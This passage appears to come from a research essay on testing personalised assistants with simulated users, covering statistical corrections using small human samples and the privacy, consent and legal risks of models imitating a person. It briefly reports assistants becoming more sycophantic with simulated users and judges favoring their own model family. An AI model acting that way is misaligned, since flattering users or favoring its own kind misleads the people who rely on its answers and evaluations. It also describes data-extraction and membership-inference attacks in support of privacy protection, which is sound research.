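Practice of this kind can still be useful. Dietz and colleagues used a language model called Umbrela to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition. The results improved according to human judgments, but Umbrela could no longer measure the improvement reliably. It scored twelve systems above 0.95, while human judgments put them between 0.68 and 0.72. It also disagreed with people about which of two reordered systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as for the original systems.

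The full test has this problem by design, because the assistant is supposed to learn from simulated Ruth. If too few of Ruth's own choices are left to score the assistant on, researchers could train a second simulator on different cases, with a different underlying model, and use it only for testing.

### Correcting the result with a small human sample

No set of precautions guarantees that the errors are independent, so it helps to measure them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many cheap predictions with a few real observations. The method uses the real observations to estimate how far the predictions are off on average, and subtracts this error from the result:

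corrected estimate = (average of all simulated verdicts) − (average of simulated minus human verdicts on the paired trials)

Suppose simulated users prefer assistant B to assistant A in 62% of 5,000 trials. In 200 further trials, researchers ask both the simulated user and the real person which assistant they prefer. The real people prefer B in 54% of these trials, and the simulated users prefer B in 61%. The simulated users therefore overstate B's support by 7 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

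How precise this is depends on how often the simulator and the person agree in individual trials. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

standard error = √(variance of (simulated − human) / 200 + variance of simulated / 5,000)

A preference for B is scored as 1 and a preference for A as 0. If the simulator and person agree on 90% of trials, the difference between their scores is 1 or −1 on the other 10%, and its variance is 0.10 − 0.07² = 0.095. The simulated verdicts have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The standard error is then √(0.095/200 + 0.236/5,000), or about 2.3 points.

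| Evidence used | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 simulated trials alone | 62% | 0.7 points | 61–63% |
| 200 people alone | 54% | 3.5 points | 47–61% |
| Both, if simulator and person agree on 90% of trials | 55% | 2.3 points | 51–59% |
| Both, if they agree on 64% | 55% | 4.3 points | 47–63% |

The simulated trials alone give the narrowest interval, but they only show what the simulators prefer. With the good simulator, 200 human verdicts are enough to conclude that people prefer B, which those verdicts could not show alone. The weak simulator adds more noise than information. In this example, the correction improves on using the 200 people alone only if the simulator agrees with the person on more than about 76% of trials. Kirk and colleagues' simulators ordered only 56% to 61% of pairs as the person did.

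Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the simulated verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = (human average) + λ · (simulated average on the 5,000 trials − simulated average on the 200)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, 54 + (62 − 61) = 55%, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulators out. The method chooses the weight from the data. For the weak simulator above, the best weight would be about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 54.3% with a standard error of 3.4 points. The 5,000 simulated trials would no longer make the estimate less precise, but they would barely improve it.

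*Noisy but Valid* (2026) starts from the simulators' error rates instead. In the 90% case, the simulators pick B in about 97% of trials where the person picks B and about 18% of trials where the person picks A. If *p* is the true share of people who prefer B, then 62% ≈ 97% · *p* + 18% · (1 − *p*), so *p* is again about 55%.

All these corrections can fail if the paired trials are not a fair sample. The 200 should be drawn at random from the same kind of trials as the 5,000, and the simulators must not have learned from their human verdicts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this independence. If the simulators had memorized the 200 verdicts, they would prefer B in 54% of those trials, the measured error would be zero, and the "corrected" estimate would stay at 62%. When human verdicts are too scarce to set some aside, researchers can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered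 Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). They divide the verdicts into groups, train a predictor with each group left out in turn, and measure its errors on the group it hasn't seen.

The correction also depends on what the people judge. If they only read the simulator's conversations, it accounts for the simulator's bad judgment but not its unrealistic conversation. That second error matters because Kirk and colleagues found that assistants became more opinionated and sycophantic with simulated users. It is better for each person to hold their own conversation on the same task and then give a verdict. The agreement rate will probably be lower, but the correction will cover both kinds of error.

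The method can also be used for Ruth alone, with A and B as the two copies of the assistant in the swap control. But she would have to judge the 200 paired trials herself.

### What a circular test can still catch

Defenders of simulated tests can reply that shared errors mostly raise the assistant's score. If an assistant can't satisfy a simulator that shares its base model and blind spots, it is unlikely to satisfy Ruth. A circular test would then still be a good way to find failures, even though passing it would be weak evidence that the assistant had learned her preferences.

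There is decent evidence that tests with simulated users can detect large failures. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested 25 versions of customer-service agents on tasks such as changing a flight, where the final state of a database mostly shows whether the agent succeeded. A simulated user and a judge ranked the worse of two agents higher less than 1% of the time when the agents' real success rates were far apart, but 31% of the time when the rates were within 10 points. In a separate test, the judge perfectly separated deliberately broken agents from working ones. The overall ranking was about as accurate with a simulator from another company, although judges favored agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

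But the judge has to be able to see the failure. Three people read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfied the customer would be. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the rate for the whole sample (57.3%). Among the deliberately weakened versions, the highest-rated was a conversation that broke off before the task was finished. When a model judge had access to the customer's goal and the agent's actions, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. A judge for Ruth's assistant would need to check the statute, because simulated Ruth may respond as favorably to a wrong citation as to a right one.

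The simulator must also not be harder to work with than the person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in the United States. Agents succeeded with 30.8% of real users on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated users, and with 39.0% on tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of the difference between simulated and real results is expected, because the tasks with the worst simulated results are partly those where agents were unlucky. Still, the simulator can cause a failure, so researchers should read some of the failed conversations before rejecting an assistant.

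The test can only find failures that the simulator reacts to. If the simulator's underlying model treats advice to consult a lawyer as good practice, the simulated Ruth may accept that advice every time, and an assistant that never learns to stop giving it will pass.

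## Consent and privacy when a model imitates a person

Ruth's messages to her assistant contain things she would never publish, such as a tenant's medical history or her own doubts about a case. A simulator trained on them may repeat some of that text word for word. It will also answer questions that Ruth never agreed to answer. A landlord's lawyer who got hold of it could ask what settlement she would accept. The answer would often be wrong, judging by the accuracy of digital twins, but it could still hurt her client if the other side acted on it.

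### Four kinds of consent

Ruth might agree to some uses of her messages and refuse others, so researchers should ask about each one separately.

| Consent | What it allows | What Ruth could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| To use her text | Reading her messages and counting how often she corrects the assistant | Being imitated |
| To train a model | Building her simulator and checking it against held-out messages | Having it answer questions about her politics or her clients |
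| To run it for a stated purpose | Letting it talk to the assistants being tested | Letting other people run it |
| To release it | Letting anyone download it | Very little, because strangers now have copies |

Zhu and colleagues paid PALATE's volunteers, obtained their informed consent before collecting any data, and got explicit permission to publish both the de-identified data and the LoRA weights trained on it. The download page, muset-ai's *PALATE-LoRA*, offers all five simulators under a non-commercial license. Its terms forbid impersonation, surveillance, attempts to identify the volunteers, and profiling with serious consequences.

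Nothing enforces those terms once someone has downloaded the files. The ban on impersonation is especially easy to break because the simulators are built to write as particular people, and only the user's intentions separate a simulation from an impersonation.

The release also covers the five personal rubrics, which are in effect short psychological profiles. One lists "honest vulnerability" and "permission-based tenderness" among the things a volunteer responds to. Someone who agreed to let strangers read their role-play might not have expected to see these preferences written down.

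Ruth can't know what her simulator reveals until it exists. Researchers should therefore ask her last whether they can release it, after she has talked to it and they have tried to extract her messages from it.

### What withdrawal can mean

Per-person fine-tuning makes it fairly simple for Ruth to withdraw before release. Most of what the simulator learned from her is in one small file, which researchers can delete along with her messages and her judge's rubric. They also need to delete the copies of the assistant that practiced with simulated Ruth, because their memories contain notes on her preferences.

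Nobody can recall copies of the files after release. PALATE's license, CC BY-NC 4.0, is irrevocable, so taking down the page would stop new downloads from it but wouldn't end the rights of people who already have the files. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss withdrawal in their ethics statement. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful or retrieve copies already downloaded. An honest consent form would give Ruth a deadline for stopping the release and explain how little she could undo afterwards.

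### People who never agreed

PALATE's volunteers talked only to a chatbot, so their conversations contain no messages from other people. Ruth, however, pastes in letters from tenants, and she can't consent on their behalf. Her duty of confidentiality may forbid her from sharing the letters at all. Email has the same problem, and so does Branwen's plan to train a model on his own chats, which include other people.

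A simulator learns to write Ruth's messages but not the ones she receives, which might protect her correspondents' privacy. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of protection in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared in the text the models read, but not in the plans they learned to write. The researchers then gave each model the words before a name, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue the text.

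A one-billion-weight Llama model completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after. But it produced only 15 different names both times, and for an eight-billion-weight model the count fell from 83 to 48. A looser count, which accepted any patient's name after any prompt, rose from 9,112 to 13,920 for a three-billion-weight model, though it includes lucky guesses at common names. Names that a model only reads can therefore leak, but fine-tuning didn't consistently make this worse. Text that Ruth pastes into her own messages is at greater risk because the simulator is trained directly to write it, so researchers should remove it before training.

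Researchers simulate other people without asking them because their writing is public. To test Panza, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models on the emails of four employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, after a federal regulator had published them. They also used emails from five volunteers. They anonymized three of the volunteers' collections by hand before publishing them, and withheld the other two as too sensitive. The Enron employees did not choose to take part, although the researchers did change the names of the company and its executives.

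The proposed replicas of AI safety researchers raise the same issue. Publishing an essay invites people to read and criticize it, but it doesn't authorize a model to give new opinions in the author's name. Imitating authors without permission would also add little to tests of assistants, since essays rarely show how their author reacts to a chatbot's replies.

### Getting the training text back out

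*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested whether two small models would reproduce phone numbers from the Enron emails used to train their LoRA adapters. The training data combined 2,000 emails containing phone numbers, some repeated up to five times, with 14,500 other emails. The test gave each model the text just before a phone number and checked whether it continued with exactly the right digits.

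| Phone numbers recovered | Email seen once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker wouldn't know which numbers were right, but the model's confidence is a good indicator. Given one correct and one incorrect number, both models assigned higher confidence to the correct one about 91% of the time.

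The attack requires the exact words before the number. A stranger is unlikely to have them, but someone who received part of the email thread would. The Enron emails have also been public for over twenty years, so both models may have been trained on some of the numbers before fine-tuning. That probably isn't the main reason the attack worked, because success rose so steeply with repetition. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) also compares extraction before and after fine-tuning, but for models that fill in gaps instead of writing from left to right. Almost none of its extractions from Enron emails were correct before fine-tuning, compared with 18% to 35% afterward, depending on the method. That experiment updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

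Attackers can also try to find out whether a text they already have was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Someone with a tenant's letter could use it to check whether Ruth had worked on that tenant's case. The simplest method compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from:

score = log P(text | fine-tuned model) − log P(text | original model)

A high score means that fine-tuning made this text much more likely, which suggests that it was in the training data.

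In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried this simple attack and fourteen others on models fine-tuned with LoRA. One model was trained on 10,000 conversations between people and chatbots, and the attacks had to tell 512 of those conversations from 512 that were not in its training data. Given one conversation of each kind, an attack that guessed would pick out the training conversation 50% of the time. After three training passes through the data, the simple attack was right 58% of the time, and the best attack, which focuses on the words the model gave the lowest probability, was right 72% of the time. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to 100% on some models.

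Anyone can run these attacks on PALATE, because its weights and the original model are both public. The attacks would reveal little, since the conversations are already published. But even if Ruth kept her messages private, releasing her simulator's weights could expose some of them. Her simulator might leak less than these models if it were trained on each message only once, as PALATE's was, but she probably names the same tenants and addresses many times, so it could still memorize those.

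### When weights count as personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see it and, in many cases, to have it erased. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains how this applies to models (EDPB, 2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about the people it was trained on, or that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use, so a model would not count as anonymous if a third of the phone numbers in its training data could be extracted.

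That test probably wouldn't apply to Ruth's simulator. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), the EDPB doesn't consider a model anonymous if it was specifically designed to provide personal data about the people it was trained on. One of the EDPB's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model fine-tuned on a person's messages to mimic their writing.

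The risk to the tenants matters too. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes the opinion as requiring the risk to be "insignificant for any data subject", meaning anyone the data is about. If researchers had no right to use the tenants' letters, a regulator could restrict use of the simulator or order the researchers to erase the data or retrain the model, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains.

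European regulators have not always agreed on whether language models contain personal data. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, reports that the Danish and Hamburg authorities took the view that language models as such contain none, which the firm disputes. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, guidance from the French regulator CNIL, is close to the EDPB's test and tells developers to document how likely it is that someone could identify people from a model. The disagreement matters less for Ruth, because a model built to imitate one person is very different from a general one trained on much of the web.

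The EU is revising these rules. Member state governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymized data, in which codes replace people's names. They must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

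### Research rules and digital replicas

In the United States, the main regulation on human-subjects research is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), which mostly binds federally funded studies. It covers living people about whom a researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information. Because the rule includes information a researcher "generates", it could cover a simulator's new answers about Ruth. The tenants could be research subjects too, although no researcher has met them. An ethics board can waive the requirement for their consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. People simulated from their public posts usually fall outside the rule because the posts aren't private. A company testing its own product without federal money may also fall outside it.

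Digital-replica laws offer less help because they mostly concern faces and voices. California's 2024 law on performers' contracts defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or visual likeness, and the NO FAKES bill, introduced in Congress in 2025, uses nearly the same definition. Neither would cover a simulator that only writes like Ruth, though selling it under her name could still violate the publicity rights that many states recognize.

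### Keeping the simulator close to home

Training the simulator on Ruth's own computer would avoid sharing her messages with anyone else. Panza does this for email. Nicolicioiu and colleagues fine-tuned its models on a single graphics card with under 24 gigabytes of memory, usually in less than an hour. They then ran the result on a laptop, where an average email took about six seconds to write.

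The drawback is that the model has to be smaller, since PALATE's 35-billion-weight model takes about 70 gigabytes just to store at the usual precision. Ruth might not lose much realism, though. In PALATE's comparison on two users, the LoRA simulators built on a four-billion-weight assistant had a fooling rate of 0.425, against 0.467 for the larger one. Smaller models may also leak less training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports that a 125-million-weight model reproduced 19.8% of a set of passages from its original training data, while a six-billion-weight model reproduced 70.6%.

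Training the simulation locally keeps Ruth's data private only until the test starts. Most assistants run on their developers' servers, so those developers receive the simulated Ruth's messages, including any private text they contain. Researchers should scan the messages for names and numbers before sending them.

Another option is to keep the weights private and let outsiders only query the model. This doesn't reduce fidelity, and it blocks the attacks by Ran and colleagues, which need access to the model's internal numbers. It doesn't block the phone-number attack, which needs only a prompt and a reply. A stricter arrangement would let the simulator interact only with the assistants being tested and give outsiders only the scores. Nobody could then ask it about settlements, but other researchers would also be unable to check it.

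Setting a date to delete the simulator limits how long these risks last. It also prevents researchers from using the simulator to test next year's assistants, which is one of the main reasons to build it. This may be a small loss, because Ruth's preferences and cases will have changed by then and the simulator would need new data anyway.

### Training that remembers less

Some easy changes to training can reduce the privacy risk. Ran and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, made the best attack up to 15 percentage points less accurate with little loss of performance. Fine-tuning only some of the model's layers also helped. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining several training examples into one long text sharply reduced what LoRA models memorized. The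 researchers noticed this by accident, when the models memorized too little for them to study. None of these experiments involved imitating a person, so researchers would have to check that a model trained in these ways still reproduces Ruth's preferences.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. It adds noise during training and caps the influence of each record, so that the result would have been almost as likely without any particular record:

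P(result | with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result | without it) + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Ignoring δ, including the record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most nearly 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8. The second limit guarantees very little privacy by itself.

Szep and colleagues used ε values between 2 and 8. On the hospital summaries, differential privacy cut their looser count of leaked names by more than 60%, the most of any method they tried. However, training was unstable and results varied widely between runs. Ran and colleagues could not use differential privacy without harming the model's performance. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LoRA leaks much less than other ways of fine-tuning, but still recommends strict limits,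 such as ε below 0.1. With only a few hundred messages from Ruth, the noise needed to meet that limit would probably hide most of what makes her different from other users.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each message is a record, a tenant whom Ruth mentions in 50 messages gets much weaker protection, because the ε values add up to 50 × 0.1 = 5 and the limit rises to a factor of about 148. If all of Ruth's messages are one record, the guarantee would prevent useful imitation, because her simulator would have to be almost the same as one trained without her messages.

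Another approach is to store less about each person. LINEUP, the system in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), replaces each user's private LoRA with eight numbers that adjust components shared by all users. At 32 bits each, the eight numbers hold at most 256 bits, which is too little to store a tenant's letter. It is also well below the kilobits that Branwen thinks it takes to describe someone's personality and values, so it may be too little to imitate Ruth. Withdrawal also gets harder if her data helped train the shared components, because deleting her eight numbers wouldn't remove its influence on them.

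### Sparing people's time or their privacy

The ethical case for simulation is that it spares people repeated and sometimes unpleasant testing. If a new chatbot is manipulative or cruel, no real person gets hurt during the test. Volunteers provide their data only once, and the benefits grow with every system tested.

Researchers who store both Ruth's messages and a simulator trained on them should guard the two equally well. The simulator may be more sensitive in one respect, because it can guess what she would say next or write to her colleagues in her style, and it may also reveal some of what she wrote. But anyone who steals her messages can build the simulator themselves, since Nicolicioiu and colleagues needed fewer than 100 emails for a convincing imitation. Deleting the simulator while keeping the messages would therefore protect her very little.

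An inaccurate simulator has most of these risks without the benefits, since it can still leak a tenant's phone number or fool a colleague while ranking the assistants wrongly. Ruth may not want even an accurate one. Participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues were more willing to let an assistant learn from their ratings than from their chat history. If she feels the same way, she might rather spend another hour comparing replies than hand over a month of messages.
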